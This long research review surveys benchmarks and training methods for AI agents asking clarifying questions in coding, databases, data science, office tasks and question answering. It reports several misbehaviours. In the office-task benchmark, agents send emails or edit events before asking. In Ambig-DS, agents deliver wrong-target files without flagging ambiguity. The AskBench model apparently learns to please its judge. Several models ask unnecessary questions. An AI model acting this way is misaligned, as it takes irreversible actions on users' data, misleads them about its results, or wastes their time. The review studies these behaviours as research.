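Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it could not. Most of the drop was in questions about missing and ambiguous information. Questions about contradictions dropped least, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request.

The earlier "quick pit stops" example shows why exploring matters. The word "quick" is in the request from the start, but an analyst would expect the company's documentation to define it. The agent has a good reason to interrupt the user only after it has searched the documentation and found no definition. It then has to notice that the search has failed and stop work to ask.

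A model trained on ambiguous trivia reads one sentence and decides once whether to ask. Even if it carried that skill over perfectly to databases, it would be deciding at the point where Opus noticed only one blocker in nine. Trinh and colleagues ran this test on one model and only on databases, so a model better at reading requests might notice more than 11%. The figure may also understate what Opus noticed, because a model without access to the schema may ask broader questions, which the judge rejects. Still, the size of the drop suggests that a model trained on gaps visible in the prompt would miss most of the blockers in these tasks.

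### The leaderboard in December 2026

Models have improved a great deal since these results. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Trinh and colleagues' live leaderboard for the benchmark with a score of 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00.

The chart has no metric label, and the text around it, which dates from an earlier version, describes both Ask-F1 and pass@3. Judging by the numbers, the chart very likely shows pass@3. Most of the percentages correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300 (79.67% is 239 tasks), as expected for a share of tasks solved. GPT-5.4 has 9.67% and GPT-5.3 Codex 4.33%, close to their combined pass@3 of 9% and 4% in the paper and far from their Ask-F1 of 34% and 28%.

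Some older models score differently on the chart than in the paper. Opus 4.6 scores 38.33 on the chart but 24% in the paper and the older text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 35.33 rather than 20%. Scale AI doesn't explain the change. New runs with different settings could account for it, though the two GPT models' scores hardly changed. It is therefore safer to compare scores within the chart. Opus 4.7 has the highest score there of the ten models in the table above, at 41.67, about half the leader's score.

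Since agents almost never solve these tasks without the hidden answers, a model that solves 80% of them must usually have uncovered every blocker in at least one of its three attempts. The chart doesn't split results by domain, but each domain supplies half the tasks, so even if Muse Wonder solved every task in one domain, it must have solved at least 59% in the other. The best software result in the paper was 32%. Most models failed almost every software task in the spring, but the leading models no longer do.

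However, Pass@3 doesn't count the useless questions a model asks, so a model can score high and still have poor precision. The chart also combines the 200 public tasks with the 100 that Scale AI keeps private. If developers have trained on tasks like the public ones, the rise is partly a result of training to ask rather than a property of general-purpose models.

### Differences within coding

Coding includes several kinds of task, and three other benchmarks test different parts of it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues built Ambig-SWE from 500 GitHub issues that human reviewers had judged complete. GPT-4o shortened each issue to a summary, and a simulated user kept the full version. When the prompt required the models to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issues, while Deepseek-v2 reached 59% of its own and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

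In a second test, the agents received either the summary or the full issue and could decide whether to ask questions. The researchers tried three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. The strongest raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy at this decision from 74% to 89% but lowered Deepseek-v2's from 69% to 51%, about chance. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with the middle prompt. A model's score can therefore depend as much on the prompt's wording as on the model's ability to tell summaries from full issues.

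The gaps in Ambig-SWE are fairly easy to notice. Its issue summaries lack the code snippets and error messages of the original issues, so a model could tell the two apart by length alone. Real vague issues contain more technical detail than these summaries. HiL-Bench hides its gaps in specifications that otherwise look complete, and even Opus 4.6, a later model than Sonnet 4, found only 35% of its software blockers.

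*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) used 750 short programming problems, which have no codebase to explore. Each problem had three unclear versions: one without the goal, one without a technical constraint, and one with a vague word in place of a precise term. GPT-4o wrote correct code for 89% of the clear problems, about 10% of those with a missing goal or constraint, and under 7% of those with a vague word.

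Eleven coding agents then had to ask about the gaps, either in a single reply or over a conversation with a scripted user. Li and colleagues scored the share of the user's key intentions that the questions covered. Aider with GPT-5 covered 83% in a single reply but 38% in conversation, while Claude Opus 4.1 covered 85% and 75%. The researchers report a weak correlation of 0.32 between scores in the two settings, but the correlation calculated from their published coverage scores is close to zero. Asking a good first question and keeping up a useful conversation may therefore be separate skills, even on the same problems. However, the two settings probably differ in more than length, because every agent scored lower in conversation even though more turns give more chances to cover an intention.

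*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark closest to paid work, with 100 projects adapted from jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, with no limit on the number of rounds. After the conversation ends, two separate copies of the agent continue from that point. One builds the software, which has to pass every acceptance test. The other answers questions about what the client wanted, and the clarification score is based on its answers to all 512 questions across the projects.

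Models completed far more projects when they could ask the client questions. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects with no client contact, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Across nine models, the clarification score and the share of completed projects had a correlation of 0.89. Some of that correlation may reflect general ability, which helps a model both explain requirements and meet them.

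Six of the nine models also appear on the HiL-Bench leaderboard.

| Model | HiL-Bench, pass@3 | SWE-Clar, clarification score | SWE-Clar, projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 87.5% | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.3% | 76.8% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0% | 84.0% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 56.3% | 73.2% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.7% | 76.9% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 78.1% | 57% |

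GPT-6 Astra leads on both HiL-Bench and SWE-Clar, but GPT-5.6 Sol comes last of the six models on HiL-Bench and third on SWE-Clar. This is probably because SWE-Clar has a separate phase for questions and tells the agent to clarify the important details, whereas in HiL-Bench the agent has to interrupt its own work to ask. GPT-5.6 Sol may be good at questioning a client when told to, but poor at noticing midway through a task that it needs to ask something. The comparison is rough because SWE-Clar ran every model at its highest reasoning effort, while the HiL-Bench chart gives no effort setting for these six.

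### Data analysis and office work

An analyst who builds a predictive model has to know which quantity to predict and how the client will score the predictions. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) removes one or the other piece of information from existing data-science tasks. In 51 tasks, it makes the target ambiguous. One of these originally asked the agent to predict a column of bicycle rentals called "count". The altered version renames that column "val_1", adds an equally plausible "val_2", and asks for a prediction of "value". In another 61 tasks, the paper keeps the target and removes the scoring metric.

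Five models first worked without being invited to ask questions. They predicted the wrong target in 39 to 63% of the runs, and the resulting files looked normal. The final answer flagged the ambiguity in a way that would let the user correct it in at most 4% of the runs, even though some models had acknowledged it in their working notes.

The researchers then let each agent ask one question before it started, under either a permissive prompt or a conservative one. With the conservative prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of the ambiguous target tasks and in none of the complete ones. On the tasks with a missing metric, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 5% of cases and GPT-5.4 in none under the same prompt. The permissive prompt produced more questions about real gaps but also many unnecessary ones. On complete target tasks, 88% of Haiku's questions were about style. No combination of model and prompt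 worked well on both sets of tasks.

These two sets of tasks use the same harness and belong to the same profession, yet a prompt that suits one fails on the other. Stoisser and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes because the sets come from different source benchmarks. It may also be reasonable to ask less about the metric. GPT-5.4 lost 0.29 points on a 0-to-1 scale when the target was ambiguous and 0.04 when the metric was missing, and it still pursued the right objective in 72% of the runs without a metric. By the value-of-information rule, a question about the metric is therefore worth less. An ask rate of zero is still too low, because the answer improved the score on average.

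Office work adds the risk that a wrong guess can't be undone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 tasks, 45 of them ambiguous, that involve email, calendars and support tickets. In one, the user wants Alice's "Q3 Plan" email forwarded, but Alice sent two emails with that subject. The agent's instructions are to ask if a request is ambiguous. Eleven models still changed data before asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs, for example by sending an email or editing an event.

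The rate of acting too soon ranged from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2, but it varied even more between situations. The models acted too soon in 11% of runs when the ambiguous item stood alone, 62% when the relevant records were in two different tools, and 76% when the item belonged to an email thread, a recurring series or a group of linked tickets. Each situation had only 8 to 13 ambiguous tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain. The agents had all the data from the start, so the difference can't come from a failure to explore. A model that asks which of two unrelated emails the user means may not ask when both are in the same thread.

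Four of the models were also tested on HiL-Bench. From most to least restrained in the office tasks, they are Gemini 3.1 Pro (20.0%), GPT-5.4 (26.7%), Claude Opus 4.6 (31.1%) and MiniMax M2.5 (37.8%). They rank in the same order by Ask-F1 score on software tasks, but on database tasks Opus moves from third to first. This is weak evidence of a common ability across tasks, since Gemini and Opus differ by only five office tasks.

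### The same model in another harness

Differences between tasks are hard to interpret if the harness, the software around the model, has an equally large effect. In *HiL-Dynamics* (May 2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in harnesses that programmers use, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With the default instructions, Codex solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code 3%. In the original benchmark's research harness, GPT-5.5 had solved 29% of all tasks and 32% of the software tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 had solved 27% and 15%.

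Codex and Claude Code each have a built-in tool for asking questions, but the agents seldom used it. In some cases the harness discourages or blocks questions after the planning phase. The researchers then added a separate ask_human tool and detailed guidance on when and how to ask. With these additions, Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%.

Codex and Claude Code responded to different wording. The most effective change for Codex was an order to ask questions, with a warning that it would otherwise fail. This raised its questions from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt, but added only 0.9 per attempt in Claude Code. Claude Code improved more when the researchers removed its permission to infer answers from the codebase. That change did not help Codex, which by then was already asking about as much as it could.

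These instructions work partly because every HiL-Bench task is missing something, so telling the model to ask is always right. Trinh and colleagues don't report how the instructions affect requests that are already complete. But the improvement shows that GPT-5.5 could ask far more useful questions than it did by default. A low score in a particular product may therefore reflect the product's settings more than the model's ability. This matters for tests of transfer, because a model trained in one harness and tested in another may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the new task.

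### When the answer is in the project

In all these benchmarks, the user has the missing information, but the project itself is often a better source. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. But the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project without asking.

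Their own benchmark, TiGanEval, consists entirely of such cases. A user whose checkout page keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that the first payment usually went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry charges the customer twice. The user doesn't know this and can't supply the requirement when asked, so the agent has to read the logs.

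The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. Eight leading models fully solved 61 to 83% of the tasks with the complete specification. With only the user's partial instruction, their success rates at the first submission were 53 to 67 percentage points lower. The loss was larger in research, where the models met 30 to 66% as many requirements as they did with the complete specification, compared with 56 to 81% in software. Liu and colleagues explain that a missed software requirement tends to show up when the agent runs the code. A missed research requirement, such as a control condition, causes no error, so the agent has to find it in the records.

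An agent that asked about every gap would do well on HiL-Bench, where searching can't supply the answers, but would waste the user's time on TiGanEval. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find, while Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked right away, sometimes about details that were in the code. By exploring first, Claude Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information with four questions per issue as Qwen 3 Coder did with six.

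## Does asking learned elsewhere carry over to question answering and dialogue?

Four research groups have trained models to ask clarifying questions in one setting and then tested them on question answering or dialogue. Wherever they measured how often the model asked before and after training, the trained model asked about more of the unclear requests, but the increase ranged from about 2 to 37 percentage points.

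### AmbigQA, Abg-CoQA and MultiWOZ

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) is built from questions that people typed into Google. One of them, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?", has two correct answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened generally on 16 November. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 of these questions and found more than one answer to about half. Researchers who use AmbigQA to test clarification assume that a model should ask a clarifying question when a question has several answers and otherwise just answer it.

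Many of these ambiguities don't show in the question itself. The Harry Potter question would seem clear to someone who had never heard of the premiere. Another question asks how many career sacks the American footballer Clay Matthews has, and only a reader who knows that two players have that name would see the ambiguity. AmbigQA's original task is to list all the answers, each with a reworded question that fits it. Min and colleagues preferred this to prolonging the user's search with a clarifying question. A model that gave both release dates would therefore serve the user well but fail a test of whether it asks.

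In *Abg-CoQA* (2021), Guo, Zhang and colleagues collected questions from conversations about short passages. In one passage, a news story, the Dallas police name a teenage suspect but CNN withholds the name. The answer to "Was he identified by name?" is therefore yes for the police and no for CNN. The model is given the passage, so it can find both readings by checking the question against the text. Only 994 of the 8,615 questions are ambiguous, even though the researchers selected questions that were likely to be. The labels are also uncertain. When two annotators judged the same 68 questions, their Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

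MultiWOZ tests models on whole conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis. In the original data, one crowdworker played a user with a goal and another played an assistant with access to a database. In an example from *MultiWOZ 2.1* (2019), a user wants to book a hotel and a taxi to it, and the assistant has to find out the user's requirements, search the database and make both bookings. The transfer test described below uses *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021), which corrected the labels in the validation and test conversations.

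### From coding help to questions about a story

Wu, Galley and colleagues trained a version of CollabLLM on simulated conversations about coding and then tested it on Abg-CoQA without further training. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model, Llama-3.1-8B. But it also asked for clarification on 27.7% of the clear questions, compared with 9.6% for the original. GPT-4o, which had no such training, asked on 15.4% of the ambiguous questions and 4.4% of the clear ones.

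This result looks better on macro accuracy than on macro F1. Macro accuracy (balanced accuracy) rose from 53.3% to 62.6%, well above GPT-4o's 55.5%. Macro F1 rose only from 53.3% to 55.1% and remained below GPT-4o's 56.6%. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the decision to ask and one for the decision to answer. Unlike macro accuracy, it falls when most of a model's questions are unnecessary, which easily happens if most requests are clear.

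According to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), the Abg-CoQA test set has 123 ambiguous questions and 932 clear ones. By those counts, CollabLLM asked for clarification on roughly 45 more ambiguous questions and 170 more clear ones than the original model did. The change would be a considerable improvement for users who are unclear half the time, but most of the extra clarifying questions would be a nuisance to users who are unclear about one time in nine, as in this test.

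Wu and colleagues conclude that CollabLLM's collaborative behaviour generalises beyond its training domain. The rise in the ask rate supports transfer, since the subject, the form of the output and the source of the ambiguity all differ from coding. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because the prompt format that Wu and colleagues publish contains the story and the question but none of the earlier conversation. Guo and colleagues' annotators saw one or two earlier turns when they judged whether a question was ambiguous, and some of the questions are as short as "What?" If the models were given no earlier turns, some questions labelled clear were ambiguous without that context, and part of the rise in false asks was reasonable.

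A prompt may also explain some of the rise. Wu and colleagues publish a system prompt that tells the assistant always to ask for clarification when a message is unclear, but they don't say which models received it in this test. On the coding task, they compared CollabLLM with the original model given a prompt that encouraged questions. That prompt raised the original model's interactivity score, as rated by a judge, from 22.0 to 33.7, while CollabLLM scored 52.0. They report no such comparison for Abg-CoQA.

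### From vague chat requests to trivia

Zhang, Bao and colleagues trained models with DialogGRPO on VagueBench, a dataset they built from more than 100,000 requests to a commercial assistant. They removed greetings, unsafe content, requests that relied on an earlier conversation, and requests with too little detail to remove any. This left 4,930 complete requests, about 5% of the original set. Nearly half are for advice or analysis, and another 31% are for information. Two runs of the model GLM-5 listed the goals and details in each request, and GPT-5.4 resolved differences between the two lists. The average request has 1.4 goals and 4.6 details.

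The researchers then had a language model write two vaguer versions of each request. Suppose a user asks for a five-bullet summary of an article, focusing on its economic implications. The intent-vague version hides the goal but keeps the details: "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications." The fully vague version is just "Help me work on this article." On average, the intent-vague version keeps 77% of the pieces of information in the original request, and the fully vague version keeps 19%.

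Two human annotators judged 100 of the vague requests and thought nearly all of them called for a question. But they saw the complete request next to the vague one, which made the missing information hard to overlook. Their judgement confirms that something is missing, but not that an assistant should always ask. In the intent-vague example, most people would correctly guess that the user wants a summary.

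The test set contains 250 requests in all three versions, and the other 4,680 were used for training. After training, Qwen3.5-27B asked clarifying questions on 88.4% of the intent-vague requests, up from 1.6%. This was close to its rate of 91.2% on the fully vague requests. It still seldom asked about complete requests. Its final answers also improved. On the fully vague requests, the score for covering what the user wanted without unsupported additions rose from 0.38 to 0.67 out of 1.

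On AmbigQA, which was new to the model, Qwen's ask rate on ambiguous questions rose from 1.1% to 16.3% after training. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma3-27B in the same way, and its ask rate rose from 1.1% to 34.4%, about twice Qwen's, although the two trained models had performed about equally well on VagueBench. Success on the training task is therefore a poor guide to how much of the behaviour a model will carry over. Both trained models asked more often than GPT-5.4 (5.1%) and GLM-5 (0.9%).

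The most likely reason for the drop from about 90% to these figures is that the two datasets contain different kinds of ambiguity. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity that shows in the wording from ambiguity that only someone with the relevant knowledge would notice. Any reader can see that "Help me work on this article" is incomplete, but the question about Clay Matthews looks complete unless the reader knows that two players share the name. A model that recalls only one of them has no reason to ask. Training on VagueBench gives a model little practice at recalling facts that would reveal a second meaning.

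*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) adds that a model answering AmbigQA's questions from memory may also be uncertain because it doesn't know the answer, so the trained models could have asked some of their clarifying questions for that reason and not because they noticed an ambiguity.

Zhang and colleagues don't report a false-ask rate for AmbigQA. Their Ask F1, which measures how well a model decides whether to ask or answer across all the questions, rose from 2.1% to 26.3% for Qwen and from 2.2% to 44.7% for Gemma. These gains are large, but a model that always asked would score about 68%.

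The same researchers also tested transfer in the opposite direction, from CollabLLM's training tasks to vague chat requests, by running the released CollabLLM model on VagueBench. Its ask rate was 3.2% on the intent-vague requests and 4.4% on the fully vague ones, compared with 0.8% and 1.2% for the original Llama-3.1-8B. When they trained the same Llama model with DialogGRPO, it reached 76.6% and 82.0%, so the model's small size wasn't the obstacle.

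The low rates are surprising after CollabLLM's rise of 37 points on Abg-CoQA, since a fully vague request seems to call for a question much more obviously than a subtle ambiguity in a story does. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to CollabLLM's training on documents, code and mathematics, but that training didn't prevent a large rise on stories. The rates may be low partly because they count a reply as an answer if it gives a substantive answer and adds an optional question at the end, as CollabLLM may often do. Their standard system prompt also describes the model only as a helpful assistant, which would lower the rates if CollabLLM depends on a prompt that encourages questions. Whatever the cause, CollabLLM's result on Abg-CoQA can't be taken as typical of how it behaves on other unfamiliar tasks.

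### Completing a booking

Zhang and colleagues tested models on MultiWOZ using the procedure from *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025). A simulated user has a goal, and at each step the model can ask a question, give a response or call the booking system. The conversation ends when the model signals that the task is complete or after 20 turns. DialogGRPO raised the share of completed tasks from 11.4% to 24.7% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 15.1% to 17.8% for Gemma3-27B. GPT-5.4 completed 39.9%.

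Task completion depends on much more than asking questions. To book the hotel and taxi, the model has to ask what the user requires, send the right values to the database, choose and book a hotel that fits, and then book a taxi to that hotel. A model that asks every necessary question but gets one field wrong fails the task. A model can also ask more questions without getting better at noticing what information is missing, because the booking form shows which fields are still empty.

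Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's ability to carry out the task limits the MultiWOZ score, and they don't report how often the models asked questions on that test. Those rates could help explain why Gemma, which showed the larger rise in asking on AmbigQA, gained only 2.7 points on MultiWOZ while Qwen gained 13.3. Better general ability probably doesn't explain Qwen's gain, since its scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed. But none of those benchmarks tests the use of a booking system, so the training may have improved some part of the conversation other than asking.

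Acikgoz and colleagues trained a model to ask clarifying questions on the target task, using 25,000 conversations based on MultiWOZ, and its success rate rose 20.6 points, from 25.6% to 46.2%. They rewarded the format and quality of the questions, not whether the booking succeeded, so better asking can improve task completion considerably. Qwen gained 13.3 points without any MultiWOZ training, about two thirds as much, although the base models differ.

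### From financial tables to quiz questions

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a dataset of questions about financial tables and text. A typical ambiguous question asks for the operating loss carryforward when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The training method, CIGAsk, rewards clarifying questions whose answers make the correct figure more likely, and adds a separate bonus or penalty that depends on whether the request was labelled ambiguous. After initial fine-tuning on examples, the model never asked for clarification. After reinforcement learning, it did so for 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones.

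Li and colleagues then gave the trained model 500 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and 500 from NQ Open, the collection of Google searches that AmbigQA draws on. The prompt allowed it to think, ask or answer. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of the NQ Open questions. When it had to answer directly, it did about as well as the original model, so the training hadn't damaged its knowledge.

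This test was meant to check whether the model now asks too many questions, and the result is reassuring. It can't show that the ability to ask carried over, because Li and colleagues don't separate the ambiguous questions from the clear ones or report how often the original model asks under the same prompt. The model would ask rarely here if it had become careful about when to ask, or if it had learned to ask only about financial tables.

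The published examples are more encouraging. In response to "who won oscar for best director this month", the model asked which year the user meant. When a user named a season of a television series but not the episode, it asked for the episode. These questions suggest that some of the behaviour carried over, though a few chosen examples can't show how much.

The low rates may also mean that the model asks too little. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) warns that questions in TriviaQA and NQ Open often have more than one interpretation, and Min and colleagues found several answers to over half of the NQ Open questions. If half of Li and colleagues' NQ Open sample was ambiguous, the model asked about at most one in five of the ambiguous questions.

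Li and colleagues also report that CIGAsk "transfers across datasets", including Abg-CoQA and the AmbigQA questions. In those experiments, they used the same method to train a model on each new dataset. The results therefore show that the method works on other data, but not whether a model trained on financial tables would ask clarifying questions about stories or trivia.

### What AskBench means by unseen domains

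In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) claim strong generalisation to unseen domains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and medical questions from which a language model had removed important facts. In one example, the original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, but the model sees only that "a patient presents with chest pain" and has to make a diagnosis from an ECG. Each question comes with a list of the missing facts. During training and testing, a judge model, Qwen3-30B, plays the user and checks which of these facts the model has asked for.

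AskBench, the researchers' benchmark, applies this procedure to four existing sets of questions. Two cover mathematics and medicine, the subjects used in training. The other two, GPQA-d (graduate-level science questions) and BBH (a collection of reasoning problems), are the unseen domains. They test new subjects in the same format, with gaps made in the same way and the same judge, simulated user and three-turn limit.

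Within that format, the behaviour carried over well. Zhao and colleagues measure coverage, the share of final answers that the model gave only after it had obtained every missing fact. Training raised coverage from 34.0% to 83.0% in mathematics and from 0.8% to 55.5% in medicine. In the unseen subjects, coverage rose from 15.0% to 83.6% in science and from 29.7% to 63.3% on the reasoning problems. Prompting the untrained model to ask for missing information raised coverage less, to 56.4% in science and 45.7% on the reasoning problems.

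Some of the improvement may come from learning to satisfy the judge, which rewarded the model in training and also graded the tests. The trained model's score on ordinary, complete MedQA medical exam questions rose from 65.3% to 93.6%. Another version, trained to correct false claims in a request, scored 99.2%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to answer medical questions better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it had probably learned to write answers that this judge accepts. The same effect could inflate coverage.

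The version trained on false claims was also tested on questions with missing facts, which were not part of its training. It achieved 80.7% coverage across the four subjects, compared with 67.9% for the version trained on missing facts. But it asked an unnecessary further question in 14.1% of cases, compared with 3.0% for the other version. Training a model to check requests for errors therefore seems to help it check for missing facts, at least when the two tests share a format.

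AskBench's questions with missing facts all need at least one clarifying question, so they can't show whether the model would answer a complete request without asking one. Zhao and colleagues tested this on IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions written for agents with tools. IN3 is also the closest of their tests to a new kind of task, although the models only discussed the instructions rather than carrying them out. The trained model asked clarifying questions for 94.1% of the vague instructions, up from 64.7%. It responded directly to 62.5% of the clear ones, down from 100%.

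The published IN3 rates are all consistent with a sample of 17 vague and 8 clear instructions. If so, the trained model asked for clarification on 16 vague instructions, up from 11 before training, and responded directly to 5 clear ones, down from 8. When Zhao and colleagues ran a stricter version with only two turns, the untrained model asked for clarification on 14 of the 17 vague instructions and the trained model on 15, while direct responses to clear instructions fell from 8 to 4. The gain on vague instructions therefore nearly disappeared in the stricter version, but the increase in unnecessary questions remained. Zhao and colleagues describe the extra asking as a cautious bias that developers can adjust.

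### How the transfer compares with the original gain

The table shows each model's improvement on its training task next to its result on the new test. An arrow separates the results before and after training. For CIGAsk, the "before" result comes from the model after its initial fine-tuning.

| Trained model | Result on its training task | New test | Result on the new test | False-ask rate on the new test |
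|---|---|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM, coding version | Share of programs passing tests 9.3% → 13.0%; no ask rate | Abg-CoQA | Ask rate 16.3% → 52.8% | 9.6% → 27.7% |
| CollabLLM, released version | No ask rate | VagueBench, fully vague | Ask rate 1.2% → 4.4% | Not reported |
| DialogGRPO, Qwen3.5-27B | Ask rate 2.0% → 91.2% (fully vague) | AmbigQA | Ask rate 1.1% → 16.3% | Not reported |
| | | MultiWOZ | Tasks completed 11.4% → 24.7% | Not measured |
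| DialogGRPO, Gemma3-27B | Ask rate from below 3% to about Qwen's level | AmbigQA | Ask rate 1.1% → 34.4% | Not reported |
| | | MultiWOZ | Tasks completed 15.1% → 17.8% | Not measured |
| CIGAsk, Qwen2.5-7B | Ask rate 0% → 87.3% | TriviaQA | Asked about 5.6% of all questions | Not reported |
| | | NQ Open | Asked about 9.4% of all questions | Not reported |
| AskBench model, Qwen2.5-7B | Coverage 34.0% → 83.0% (mathematics), 0.8% → 55.5% (medicine) | New subjects, same format | Coverage 15.0% → 83.6% (science), 29.7% → 63.3% (reasoning) | No complete requests |
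| | | IN3 | Ask rate 64.7% → 94.1% | 0% → 37.5% |

Only the AskBench model improved about as much in new subjects as in its training subjects, and there the format and the type of gap stayed the same. DialogGRPO's models faced a different type of gap on AmbigQA, and their ask rates rose by 15 and 33 points, compared with about 89 points for Qwen on fully vague requests. Trained models therefore seem to handle a change of subject more easily than a change in what makes a request unclear. However, the evidence comes from different models and training methods, and none of the four groups varied the two separately.

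A more serious weakness is that neither Zhang and colleagues, on AmbigQA, nor Wu and colleagues, on Abg-CoQA, report results for a model that was only prompted to ask. A prompt alone made the untrained Qwen3.5-27B ask about nearly half of the fully vague requests, so an instruction to ask may have raised the ask rate on these tests as much as the training did.

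## Does asking learned elsewhere carry over to coding, databases and agent tasks?

Transfer from question answering to technical work is of most practical interest. Ambiguous questions are easy to collect, and a model can deal with one in a single step. Software tasks with realistic gaps take much more work to make. For example, each HiL-Bench task went through five or six rounds of human review before Trinh and colleagues accepted it. If a model could learn to ask clarifying questions by training on trivia, and then also ask them while repairing code, developers could skip most of that work.

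There seems to be no published test of whether asking learned elsewhere carries over to coding, databases or agent tasks. CollabLLM's transfer test was in the opposite direction, from coding to questions about stories, and Acikgoz and colleagues both trained and tested their model on bookings. The nearest results are the AskBench model's on IN3 and the DialogGRPO models' on MultiWOZ, but they are weak substitutes because neither test involves writing a program or a database query.

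Asking learned on trivia may carry over poorly to code, both because many gaps appear only during the work and because code calls for different questions. When Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed one to three kinds of information from software issues, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% over 700 cases. Missing error information, such as a crash message, seemed to matter most, and a missing description of the correct behaviour mattered less, although the margins of error overlap. A model trained on trivia learns to ask which film or year the user means, but has no occasion to learn that an error message may be worth more than a description of the desired result.

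A model trained on trivia also doesn't learn which questions users can answer, because someone who asks when a film came out knows which film they mean. A user reporting a bug may not know the internal state of the cache manager, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues give as an example of an overly technical thing to ask about.

The available evidence therefore comes from models trained to ask in one kind of technical or agent task and tested on another. Results from training and testing on the same kind of task provide a useful baseline for how much training can achieve.

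### Training and testing within coding

ClarifyCoder is a useful comparison because Wu and colleagues trained it on coding problems directly. They started from 10,000 programming problems and had Google's Gemini rewrite each one to make it ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Gemini also wrote the clarifying questions that a programmer should ask about each altered problem. This gave 29,896 examples, which they used to fine-tune DeepSeek Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters. The test problems come from a different collection, HumanEval, but they are also ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

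After training, the model asked questions on 63.6% of the test problems, up from 24.1%. A judge model rated its questions as good on 51.9% of the problems, up from 21.3%. The table breaks down the results by type of gap. "Correct code" is the share of problems solved after any questions and answers. The last row includes problems that combine two types of gap.

| Type of gap | Ask rate before | Ask rate after | Correct code before | Correct code after |
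|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 15.2% | 62.8% | 48.1% | 23.7% |
| Contradictory | 1.8% | 48.8% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| Incomplete | 51.2% | 76.2% | 32.3% | 32.4% |
| All problems | 24.1% | 63.6% | 42.0% | 29.4% |

After training, the model asked far more often but wrote correct code less often. This was clearest on the contradictory problems. The original model hardly ever asked about them and still solved 67%, compared with 74% of the unaltered problems, so even perfect questions could have added only about 7 points. The trained model scored 31 points lower than the original on the contradictory problems.

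The model could still program, since it solved 75% of the unaltered problems, so the loss must come from what happened after it asked its question. The new training examples all end with the question, so they gave the model no practice in turning an answer into code. This may be why it did so badly. Wu and colleagues call its coding performance competitive, but that is true only of the unaltered problems.

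The result for the unaltered problems also gives a rough upper limit on how often the model asked unnecessary questions. If the model was free to ask on those problems and asking counted as a failure, it asked on at most a quarter of them.

Wu and colleagues argue that recognising an unclear request is a basic ability that should help with many kinds of problem-solving, but they tested it only on short programming problems. Fine-tuning produced a rise of about 40 points on new problems with a familiar type of gap. They did not test whether the improvement carries over to databases or long repairs.

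Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig also stayed within one kind of task, but avoided the loss of coding ability by training a separate model to ask questions. Their 8-billion-parameter module, CLARITI, questions a simulated user before an unchanged coding agent starts work. The agent then fixed 36.8% of the underspecified issues. The success rate was about the same when GPT-5 asked the questions, but GPT-5 used 5.1 questions per issue, compared with 3.0 for CLARITI.

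### From databases to software and back

Trinh and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer between technical tasks, using HiL-Bench. They trained Qwen3 32B twice, once on 120 database tasks and once on 120 software tasks, and kept 30 tasks of each kind for testing. The table gives the Ask-F1 scores.

| Test tasks | Untrained model | Trained on the other kind | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
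| Databases | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% |

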